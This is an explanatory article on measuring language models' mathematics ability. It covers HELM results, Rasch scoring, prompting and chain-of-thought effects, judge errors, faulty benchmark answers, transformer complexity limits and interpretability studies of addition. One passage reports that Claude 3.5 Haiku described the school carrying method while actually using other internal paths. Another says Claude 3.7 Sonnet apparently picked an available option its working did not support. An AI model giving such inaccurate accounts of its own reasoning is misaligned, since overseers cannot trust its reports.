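This is evidence of a relative weakness in two models, since other models with similar results elsewhere did better at mathematics. A relative weakness in language models generally would be harder to establish by comparing the columns, because the benchmarks are scored differently. Guessing earns 25% on GPQA, 10% on a ten-option MMLU-Pro question and almost nothing on Omni-MATH. WildBench's scores are ratings of quality, so a response that the judges rate 7 out of 10 contributes 0.67 even though nobody has checked it against a correct answer. Even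 if every model had its lowest score on Omni-MATH, the most obvious explanation would be that olympiad problems are hard.

The columns also overlap, because MMLU-Pro contains mathematics. One of its problems is to find the area of a triangle with altitudes of 10, 12 and 15. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on MMLU-Pro, correctly wrote the sides as $2K/10$, $2K/12$ and $2K/15$, where $K$ is the area. It then halved the third side by writing that $2K/15$ equals $2K/30$, and a few lines later it stated that the algebra simplified to $60\sqrt{7}$, about 159. The correct area is $240\sqrt{7}/7$, about 91.

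CRFM classified this as an arithmetic error, but Claude's answer also does not follow from its working. Heron's formula, which gives a triangle's area from its sides, yields about 192 for Claude's mistaken values, and that is not among the ten options. Claude's answer was one of the options, so the model seems to have skipped the hard part of the calculation and picked an available answer. Claude chose a sound method but carried it out incorrectly, the reverse of GPT-3's failure on the kennel problem.

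The launch list also leaves out OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at mathematics at the time and a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. CRFM chose models that their developers presented as flagships, and OpenAI's entries were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But o1 had come close to a perfect score on Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned GSM8K questions, and according to Epoch AI it led the general capability index for a little over three months, longer than any model except GPT-4. The launch ranking is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models could do in March 2025.

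### Separating a model's ability from a test's difficulty

A low score can come from a weak model or a hard test, and the percentages alone can't distinguish the two. In June 2025, CRFM added a method to HELM that estimates them separately. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$. The probability of a correct answer is

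$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. When ability is three units higher, the chance is 95%.

CRFM fitted the formula to the answers of 183 language models on more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, including GSM8K, and then tested it on answers held back from the fitting. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the formula assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 83% of the time, which is fairly good for a formula with a single number per model. The remaining errors could be due to unreliability, but also to models being good at one topic and bad at another.

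The main purpose is to make testing cheaper by choosing the questions that reveal most about a given model. Under the Rasch model, the information in one answer is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer. This is greatest, at 0.25, when $P$ is 50%, and falls to 0.0475 when $P$ is 95%. For a model that scores 95% on a saturated test such as GSM8K, a typical question therefore provides about a fifth as much information as a well-chosen harder one.

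The Rasch model can't show whether language models as a group are weak at mathematics. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all of them failed at long division, it would rate long division as difficult and leave its estimates of their abilities unchanged. Detecting a weakness that all models share requires an outside standard, such as people's results on the same questions.

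### Maintenance mode

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers look after the software as time allows and the existing leaderboards stay online, but the team adds no new evaluations to them. The team still posts some corrections, such as a note added to the *HELM Arabic* (2025) leaderboard on 3 June about a bug that had left out the passages some questions referred to.

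The official leaderboards therefore have no results for models released after that date, such as the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Epoch AI lists as released on 16 June 2026. Volunteers can still add notable models to the software, and anyone can use it to test a newer model on Omni-MATH. The software may need repairs first, because HELM relies on outside services that can change or disappear, including the models that act as judges.

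## How prompts, answer formats and grading change a mathematics score

A model can lose marks on a mathematics question because it can't do the mathematics, or because of an unhelpful prompt, a strict marking program or a wrong reference answer. These testing faults lower some models' scores by a few points and others' by more than forty. They explain very little of the failure that HELM found in 2022.

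### Written working

HELM tested one effect of prompting by running MATH in two versions, one with solved examples that gave only final answers and one with examples that included a chain of thought. The scores below, from the May 2023 list in *StarCoder*, cover the 13 models that scored above zero on at least one version.

| Model | Answers only | With working | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 39.0% | 44.9% | +5.9 |
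| GLM (130B) | 0% | 5.9% | +5.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 41.0% | 43.3% | +2.3 |
| BLOOM (176B) | 4.3% | 5.5% | +1.2 |
| OPT (66B) | 4.8% | 2.9% | −1.9 |
| code-cushman-001 | 9.9% | 7.2% | −2.7 |
| OPT (175B) | 6.5% | 2.6% | −3.9 |
| J1-Jumbo v1 | 8.9% | 3.3% | −5.6 |
| Cohere Command Beta | 13.3% | 7.5% | −5.8 |
| J1-Grande v2 beta | 12.7% | 6.8% | −5.9 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 14.1% | 7.1% | −7.0 |
| StarCoderBase | 15.1% | 7.0% | −8.1 |
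| Luminous Supreme | 14.9% | 5.7% | −9.2 |

Nine of these models did worse with chain of thought, though the HELM team had expected it to give stronger results. A likely reason is that weak models make mistakes in their working. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets five steps in a row right only 17% of the time. A model that answers immediately can at least guess a small whole number. Longer completions also give a model more chances to depart from the expected format.

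The choice of prompt therefore can't rescue the weaker models of that period. None of the nine scored above 15.1% on either version.

Writing out the working matters far more for later models. *Chain of Draft* (2025) tested two of them on GSM8K. GPT-4o scored 53.3% when it had to answer immediately, in about one token, and 95.4% with a chain of thought of about 200 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 64.6% to 95.8%. GPT-4o's immediate answers scored about the same as OpenAI's code-davinci-002 did in 2022 with its working written out (52.1%), so comparing only those two scores could suggest that OpenAI had made no progress.

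Most of the benefit needs little text. When the two models wrote terse notes of about 40 tokens, both still scored 91%.

Writing out the calculations seems to matter more than writing a plan. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared several ways of answering GSM8K questions on four models. Immediate answers scored between 12.5% and 39.1%, and full chains of thought scored between 56.2% and 96.1%. When the models wrote a plan and then answered without writing out the calculations, they scored between 10.6% and 42.2%, hardly better than with immediate answers.

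A model can also write its working as a short program for a computer to run. This raised StarCoderBase's GSM8K score from 8.4% to 21.5%, so some of its failures under HELM's procedure came from carrying out the solution incorrectly.

### Turning off a model's thinking

Some reasoning models let the user switch off their chain of thought, or "thinking". For the *HELM Arabic* leaderboard, in December 2025, Stanford CRFM switched it off wherever it was optional and excluded any model whose thinking was mandatory. That makes the comparison more even and cheaper to run, but it would be a poor way to measure models' mathematical ability. HELM Arabic has no dedicated mathematics test, so its rule does not show how the team ran models with optional thinking on HELM Capabilities.

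An experiment in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the likely drawback of such a rule. It used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The table gives the model's accuracy on GSM8K, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Difference |
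|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.8% | 77.4% | +40.6 |
| GPQA | 34.3% | 42.9% | +8.6 |
| BBH | 41.6% | 98.4% | +56.8 |

The researchers then kept the direct-answer prompt but altered the model's internal activity to push it towards reasoning. The model wrote out its working again, at about the same length as before, and scored 74.8% on GSM8K. The direct-answer prompt had hidden an ability the model already had.

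Turning off thinking can thus create a relative weakness. This model loses 41 points on school mathematics and only 9 on science questions. Mathematics is not unique in this, since the puzzles suffer even more. (The evidence is also indirect. A prompt that asks for a direct answer is not the same as a developer's off switch, and a large model may lose less than a small one.)

A leaderboard that allows thinking also has to set how much thinking each model does. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the release notes for HELM's software, lists a fix in version 0.5.6 for a bug that set the wrong reasoning effort for OpenAI models. HELM scores for those models from before the fix may reflect more or less thinking than the team intended.

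### Format rules

HELM's few-shot prompts suit base models, which have learned only to continue text. After seeing five problems with short answers, a base model is likely to answer the sixth in the same way. Chat models tend to reply at length instead, and a grading program may fail to find the answer.

In HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues added the same instructions around the examples for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2. They told each model that it would see pairs of inputs and outputs, and that it should work out how they were related and then supply the last output. The instructions ended with the warning "It is critical to follow the format of the preceding outputs!" They didn't mention mathematics, so the model had to infer from the examples that it should solve a problem.

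The wrapper helped, but some chat models still lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues defended the penalty by arguing that format matters when another program has to use the answer. They conceded that it doesn't matter to a human reader, and warned people to remember the strict rule when interpreting the scores. If the aim is to measure whether models can do mathematics, the penalty is a measurement error. It may also lower the scores of stronger models more, because they have more correct answers to lose.

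A test's length limit and its rule for extracting answers can also lower a score. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) used HELM's version of GSM8K, which let a model write at most 400 tokens, and took the first number in the output as the answer. This rule works when the output is only the answer, but in the worked solution to the kennel problem, which begins with 3 × 5 = 15 and ends with 147, it would pick out the 3. The test was designed for the models of 2022, and its 400-token limit would cut off many answers from the R1-trained model, which averaged 694 tokens on GSM8K, and could cause them to be marked wrong.

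Developers have also compared models that were prompted differently. Mai and Liang noted that when Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score, obtained with an elaborate chain-of-thought method, with a GPT-4 score from ordinary five-example prompting. Part of the difference between the two scores came from the prompting method.

### Equivalent answers

Suppose the reference answer to a probability question is one half. MATH stores its answers in LaTeX, a typesetting code, so the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`. The table shows which answers three kinds of grading program would accept.

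| Model's answer | Identical text | Text clean-up | Algebra software |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `1/2` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `0.5` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `2/4` | No | No | Yes |
| one half | No | No | No |

Text clean-up, or normalisation, rewrites common variants into a standard form before comparing them, but it handles only the variants its programmers thought of. Algebra software such as SymPy reads both answers as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. It can match 2/4 with 1/2, but it can't read an answer written in words. A model judge would probably accept all five.

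Grading can be too tolerant. If the question is "Simplify 2/4", algebra software would mark the answer 2/4 correct, even though the model has not simplified the fraction. A model judge can take the question into account, but it can also make mistakes.

Omni-MATH relies on a judge because many olympiad answers are formulas that can be written in several ways. *RIMO* (2025) reprints the judge's prompt, which contains the problem, the reference answer and the "student's" answer. The judge is told to decide whether the two answers have the same meaning, despite differences in wording or format. It copies out the student's final answer, gives a verdict of true or false, and then explains the verdict, so it cannot use the explanation to reach the verdict. This probably does little harm when the answers are 7 and 8, but it could matter for two long formulas.

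### How often model judges are wrong

Comparing a final answer with a reference is easy for a model. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) checked several judges against human labels on 80 solutions. A judge that used the small model GPT-4o mini to check only the final answer agreed with the humans almost perfectly. A single judge that assessed the answer and the reasoning together agreed poorly. Splitting the assessment of the reasoning among four specialised judges made agreement high again.

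*Omni-MATH* (2024) used a cheaper grader, Omni-Judge, a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. Omni-Judge gave similar scores to GPT-4o and ranked the tested models in the same order. This is good evidence that it can replace GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that either grades correctly, because the check treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth and so could not detect wrong answers that both accepted.

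Without a reference answer, a judge more or less has to solve the problem itself, and judges do much worse. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), judges were given two models' answers to the same problem and had to decide which were correct. When exactly one answer was correct, the best judges were right about 80% of the time, and the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, about 35%.

The three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Their other errors included rejecting correct MATH solutions in unusual notation, which SymPy could resolve.

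The effect on a score depends on how good the tested model is. If it really solves a share $p$ of the problems, and the judge rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{measured score} = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

If a judge rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model that solves 10% of the problems will score 14.3%, because it gives many wrong answers and the judge accepts some of them. A model that solves 95% will score about 93.4%. Lenient judges therefore inflate the scores of weak models, so they are unlikely to explain low scores on a test such as Omni-MATH.

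Grading a whole proof is harder and leaves more room for disagreement. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared automatic verdicts with a human grader's on 1,000 proofs. When a proof had to pass all three automatic gradings, the verdicts differed on 121 proofs. Automatic grading passed 45 that the human failed and failed 76 that the human passed, so its overall pass rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than the human's.

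Some of those disagreements came from the different marking scales. The human could give any grade from 0 to 7, but the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. For a proof worth a 4 or 5, a judge had to choose between a clear fail and a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the rule wrongly passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5.

The researchers also gave 40 of the disputed proofs to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. One recurring dispute was whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and human graders could reasonably disagree about that too.

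*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that all the judges it tested were also far from ideal at marking real students' solutions. In 64 cases, Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the human one by at least two points. The most common cause, in 26 of those cases, was disagreement over how serious an error was. The judge often gave partial credit for the steps after a miscalculation, while the human graders followed a stricter marking scheme.

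### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Even a perfect judge will mark a correct answer wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Vendrow and colleagues looked for such faults in 15 older tests, six of them in mathematics, and called the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks. In one GSM8K question, ten stalls hold 20 cows each. A farmer buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls", and the task is to find how many cows are in eight stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty. A question in SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but its reference answer is 2.

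Errors in the tests caused most of the apparent failures on the easiest sets and very few on a harder one:

| Test | Faulty questions | Share of model errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 9 of 159 | 90% |
| SVAMP | 30 of 300 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 48% |
| High school mathematics (from MMLU) | 2 of 270 | 5% |

On GSM8K, the cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2 and raised average accuracy from 96.6% to 98.1%. The score changed little, but the apparent failure rate nearly halved, which matters more to someone judging a model's reliability. The cleaning would have made little difference in 2022, when most models in HELM failed at least 84% of GSM8K. Being marked wrong on all 27 faulty questions would have lowered a model's score by nine percentage points.

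Faulty questions can also change rankings. Vendrow and colleagues cite Northcutt and colleagues, who found that errors in test labels can lead people to choose the weaker of two models. The risk is greatest when scores are close. In January 2026, Vals AI's *MATH 500* page ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. Each gap is a single question, so one faulty reference answer could change the order. Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated.

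Correcting the questions doesn't fully solve this problem. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each made two errors on the corrected GSM8K questions, which were too easy to show how far apart the models were. On the corrected high school questions, o1 (at its highest setting) made one error in 268 and Llama made 28. The seven reasoning models made one to five errors on that test, and the other 17 models made six to 62.

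Audits can also introduce errors. Another team had already re-checked 100 of the same high school questions, and the two sets of corrections differed on one question. According to Vendrow and colleagues, a human expert on the other team had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### What an average score hides

A single score for MATH combines all seven subjects and all five levels of difficulty. A model that solved every problem at the first four levels and none of the 1,324 at the fifth would score 73.5%. Another model could get the same score by failing about a quarter of the problems at every level, which would make it unreliable even on easy problems.

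The seven subjects are also broad, and a model may be good at one part of geometry and bad at another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe a method for finding such weak areas automatically. It has four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each problem requires, without mentioning the problem's details.
2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar numbers.
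3. A clustering algorithm divides the problems into groups with similar skills, then divides those groups again, and continues until each problem stands alone. The result is a tree with broad skills near the top and narrow ones near the bottom.
4. A language model writes a short description of every group, starting from the bottom.

The method then calculates the tested model's accuracy for each group. On MATH, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

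Small groups of questions can have low scores by chance, so EvalTree applies a statistical test. Suppose the user counts anything below 60% as weak. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 60% would get 4 or fewer right out of 10 about 17% of the time, so that result would be poor evidence of a weakness. It would get 22 or fewer right out of 50 only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be much stronger evidence. EvalTree also looks for the narrowest group that explains the problem. If a model does badly at algebra overall but handles basic operations well, EvalTree searches further down the tree and may report abstract algebra instead.

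EvalTree tests many groups without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the reported weaknesses may be false alarms. It also labels skills as weak using a threshold that the user chooses, which doesn't account for how hard each skill is. Trigonometric geometry, for example, may be harder than counting for people as well as for models.

The reported weaknesses do seem useful, though. Zeng and colleagues generated extra training problems aimed at a model's weak areas, and these improved accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as problems aimed at mathematical reasoning in general.

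## Why calculation is hard for a transformer: theory and studies of model internals

GPT-4o did far better on GSM8K when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Part of the reason is probably the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, whether the input is "2 + 2 =" or an expression with a hundred nested brackets. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its probabilities for the next token.

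A transformer layer can process all the positions in a prompt at once, which makes the model fast to train. This helps little when each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before. If the calculation has more of these steps than the model has layers, the model has to use a method with fewer sequential steps or write out intermediate results.

### What a single pass cannot compute

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) made this idea precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate counts the 1s in its input and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate with the rule "at most three ones" outputs 0 for the input 110011, which has four. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows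 no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as n².

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that circuits of this kind can simulate any transformer with logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Attention computes averages using sums and divisions, and threshold circuits can do both in a fixed number of layers. Everything such a transformer can compute in one pass is therefore in TC⁰. The precision assumption is fairly generous, since real models use a fixed number of bits.

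A year later, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the bound to evaluating an expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations, two tasks from school mathematics. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime, so that every number fits in one token. Modulo 7, for example, 4 × 5 is 6, because 20 leaves a remainder of 6.

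Their impossibility theorems apply to transformers with any fixed number of layers and a width that grows polynomially with the length of the problem. At some length, no such transformer can answer every problem correctly in one pass, regardless of training. A transformer with few layers could still do so, but its size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's length.

These theorems depend on an unproved assumption, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. Circuits for NC¹ have gates with only two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. Researchers know that NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰ and widely believe that it contains more. The other results need different assumptions:

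| Problem | Source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate an expression with brackets, modulo a prime | Feng and colleagues | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Solve linear equations, modulo a prime | Feng and colleagues | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Decide whether a given grammar can produce a given string | Merrill and Sabharwal | TC⁰ ≠ P (problems solvable in polynomial time) |
| Decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula | Merrill and Sabharwal | TC⁰ ≠ NP (problems whose solutions are quick to check) |
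| Compute the permanent of a matrix | Merrill and Sabharwal | TC⁰ ≠ #P (counting the solutions of NP problems) |

The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. It may be the only problem in the table that transformers can be shown unable to solve in one pass without an unproven assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside a stricter version of TC⁰, in which a very fast procedure can describe the circuits. More recent work has placed transformers inside that stricter version. Together, the two results imply that a transformer cannot compute the permanent of every large matrix in one pass.

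None of these theorems gives the input length at which transformers begin to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve such problems easily when the inputs are short. The theorems also concern solving every problem of a given length exactly, so a model could fail by that standard and still be right most of the time. The theorems are a poor explanation for GPT-3's wrong answer to the kennel problem, which needed only a few operations.

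### What written steps add

Feng and colleagues also proved that a small transformer can solve both of their tasks if it writes out its working. Five layers are enough for expressions and four for equations, and the width does not have to grow with the problem. For an expression, the model carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest. Modulo 7, the working might be:

$$3 \times (2 + 4 \times (6 - 1)) = 3 \times (2 + 4 \times 5) = 3 \times (2 + 6) = 3 \times 1 = 3$$

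Each token the model writes becomes input and passes through all the layers again. Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in "effective depth". If a five-layer transformer writes 100 tokens, the last token can depend on a chain of roughly 500 layers of computation.

How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer gains as the number of written steps grows with the input length n, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The table gives the rough number of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

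| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | At most, problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | 1,000 | Any task for a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols in order and remembers one of a fixed number of states |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
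| Any polynomial in n | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton can follow five cups through a long series of swaps because it processes the swaps one by one and only has to store the current order. A transformer with no written steps can't do this for every long series if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but one that writes down the order after each swap can. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

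The bound on a single pass therefore does not limit a model that writes out many steps of working or hands the calculation to a computer program. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their formal setting does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

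The proofs for a polynomial number of steps use slightly idealised transformers, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large model for that many steps would probably be too expensive in practice. The proofs also show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. In HELM, letting models write out intermediate steps did not help most of the weaker ones on MATH.

### Whether anyone has proved the assumption

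The assumption TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ still appears to be unproved as of late November 2026, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results up to 7 October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, but no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, still called the separation a conjecture that month.

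In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP. The result again concerns the permanent, and shows that circuits that can only add and multiply need more than a polynomial number of operations to compute it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary circuits could be much more powerful, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

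Fortnow considered a solution to the P versus NP problem still far out of reach, but a day later Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. Because P contains TC⁰, such a proof would also establish that TC⁰ ≠ NP, the assumption behind the result on logical formulas. It would not settle whether TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, the impossibility theorems of Feng and colleagues would lose the assumption they rest on, but their proofs about written steps would stand because those do not use it.

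### What trained models fail to learn

The theory does not rule out multiplying two whole numbers. A threshold circuit can compute all the single-digit products at the same time and then add up the rows in a fixed number of layers. But TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass, so it does not follow that a transformer can learn to multiply that way.

Altabaa and colleagues tested how well seven theories, including the TC⁰ bound, predict what transformers learn. They compared the theories' predictions with the performance of small transformers trained on one task and of large language models. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. The "easy" predictions often rest on parameters a researcher chose by hand, or only on the lack of a proof that the task is impossible.

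One task Altabaa and colleagues tested was parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is in TC⁰, yet the small transformers could not fit even their training data. Altabaa and colleagues attributed this to a failure of training rather than a limit on what the network can express. Large language models behaved differently from the small ones, so the theories also need to account for training data.

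Feng and colleagues similarly found that transformers struggled to give direct answers. They trained models on their two mathematical tasks and on two standard programming problems, including finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy was mostly below 60%. With enough worked examples in training, models learned to write complete solutions and handled inputs longer than those they had trained on. This is good evidence that written steps help models learn, as well as expanding what they can compute in principle. However, the models were small, and each was trained on a single task with correct working to copy.

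Multiplication was the best-known failure of large models in this period. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4 to multiply increasingly long numbers, and accuracy fell steeply with length. They represented each problem as a computation graph, a diagram of the intermediate results and how they depend on one another. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that GPT-4 did worse on problems with deeper graphs. The graphs also grow quickly in size, because the school method needs 4 single-digit products to multiply two two-digit numbers, 9 for three-digit numbers and 25 for five-digit numbers.

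Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on multiplication. It did well on numbers of the lengths it had trained on but failed on longer ones, even when the training examples included the working. They concluded that the models had matched patterns from their training data and not learned a general procedure. This seems reasonable for GPT-3, but the small models that Feng and colleagues trained did extend their method to longer problems. The two studies used different tasks and training, so neither settles what transformers in general can learn. Both also tested models from 2023 or earlier.

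### Compounding error

A popular argument for a lasting weakness is that small errors must ruin any long calculation. If each step is correct with probability r, and errors are independent, then all k steps are correct with probability

$$P(\text{all correct}) = r^k$$

With steps that are 99% reliable, a 50-step calculation comes out entirely correct about 60% of the time. The result is very sensitive to the reliability of a step:

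| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose a model re-checks each step, finds 90% of its errors and corrects them without spoiling any correct step. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises from about 60% to 95%.

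Checking the final answer can help just as much, because for some problems checking an answer is far easier than finding it. To check that x = 7 and y = 3 solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, one only has to put the numbers into the equations. If a model has a 60.5% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, at least one attempt is correct about 94% of the time, and a reliable check will identify it.

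Errors are often not independent, which can make checking less useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake with the buses seemed to be tied to prime numbers, so a second attempt might well have repeated it. GPT-3 got the number of dogs wrong in the kennel problem, so rechecking its multiplication would have found no error. The formula assumes that a model makes random errors and never checks its work. For a model that can check its work, the share of errors it catches matters as much as the number of steps.

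### How numbers become tokens

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and the split may not line up with place value. Some tokenisers group digits in threes from the left, so 7512 becomes "751" and "2", while 512 stays a single token. The two numbers end in the same three digits but have no token in common. The value of a token also depends on what follows it, so "751" stands for 7,510 in 7512 but for 751 when it is the whole number.

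Grouping the digits of 7512 from the right gives "7" and "512". To add 512, the model can then add 512 to 512, keep the 024 and carry 1 to the 7, which gives 8024. Writing the number with a comma, as 7,512, can force the same split. Other tokenisers give every digit its own token, which treats digits consistently but uses more tokens for long numbers.

A model normally writes the leading digits of an answer first, although they can depend on a carry from the last digits. The sum 4,998 + 5,001 is 9,999, while 4,998 + 5,002 is 10,000, so raising the last digit of one number by one changes every digit of the answer. A model that answers immediately has to work out the carries before it writes anything. The proofs by Feng and colleagues avoid these difficulties because every number in them is a single token.

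### How models add small numbers

Several research groups have looked inside models to find out how they add without written working. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied three mid-sized open models on sums of numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, rather like the hands of clocks that go round at different speeds. On a circle with ten positions, 36 and 59 sit at 6 and 9. Turning by both amounts gives 15, which is one full turn and 5 more, so the sum ends in 5. For a circle of period T, a standard identity gives the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers:

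$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

To test the account, they replaced some of a model's internal values with values calculated from the circles and a straight line for overall size. The model could still do much of its addition, which shows that the fitted pattern carries information the model uses. Finding the pattern alone would be weaker evidence of this. The test shows less clearly how the network combines the two numbers.

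In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Many of the important neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder. Each slightly raised the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer got support from many neurons at once. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy on it much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

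*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Suppressing or replacing parts of these paths changed the model's output broadly as the researchers expected. But when they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to its calculation.

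The three accounts mostly fit together. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could take its input from a circle with ten positions, and Claude's two paths resemble the patterns for ranges and remainders that Nikankin and colleagues found. The disagreement is about whether to call the result an algorithm. The trigonometric identity works for numbers of any size, whereas a collection of learned patterns may fail outside the range covered in training. Both give the right answer on short sums, so tests on short sums can't easily distinguish them. A model that writes out a long addition column by column needs only a short sum at each step, so a bag of heuristics could be enough to add long numbers correctly.

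## Whether larger models do better at mathematics

Larger transformers can be expected to do better at mathematics because they usually have more layers, which let them carry out more steps before writing a token, and more neurons in which to store patterns like the ones that models use for addition. In 2022 larger models often did do better, but a model's training text and the way it answered could matter more than its size.

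### Size in HELM

Liang and colleagues found that size reliably predicted accuracy within a family of models that differ only in scale, but was a poor predictor across families on every scenario. On the core scenarios, every model that won more than 55% of its comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters. This assumes that text-davinci-002 is that large, although their own list gives its size as unknown. Above 50 billion parameters, size mattered less. Anthropic's model and one from Cohere, both with about 52 billion parameters, were in the top five, ahead of two models with more than 175 billion. Yandex's 100-billion-parameter model won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons, perhaps because much of its training text was Russian.

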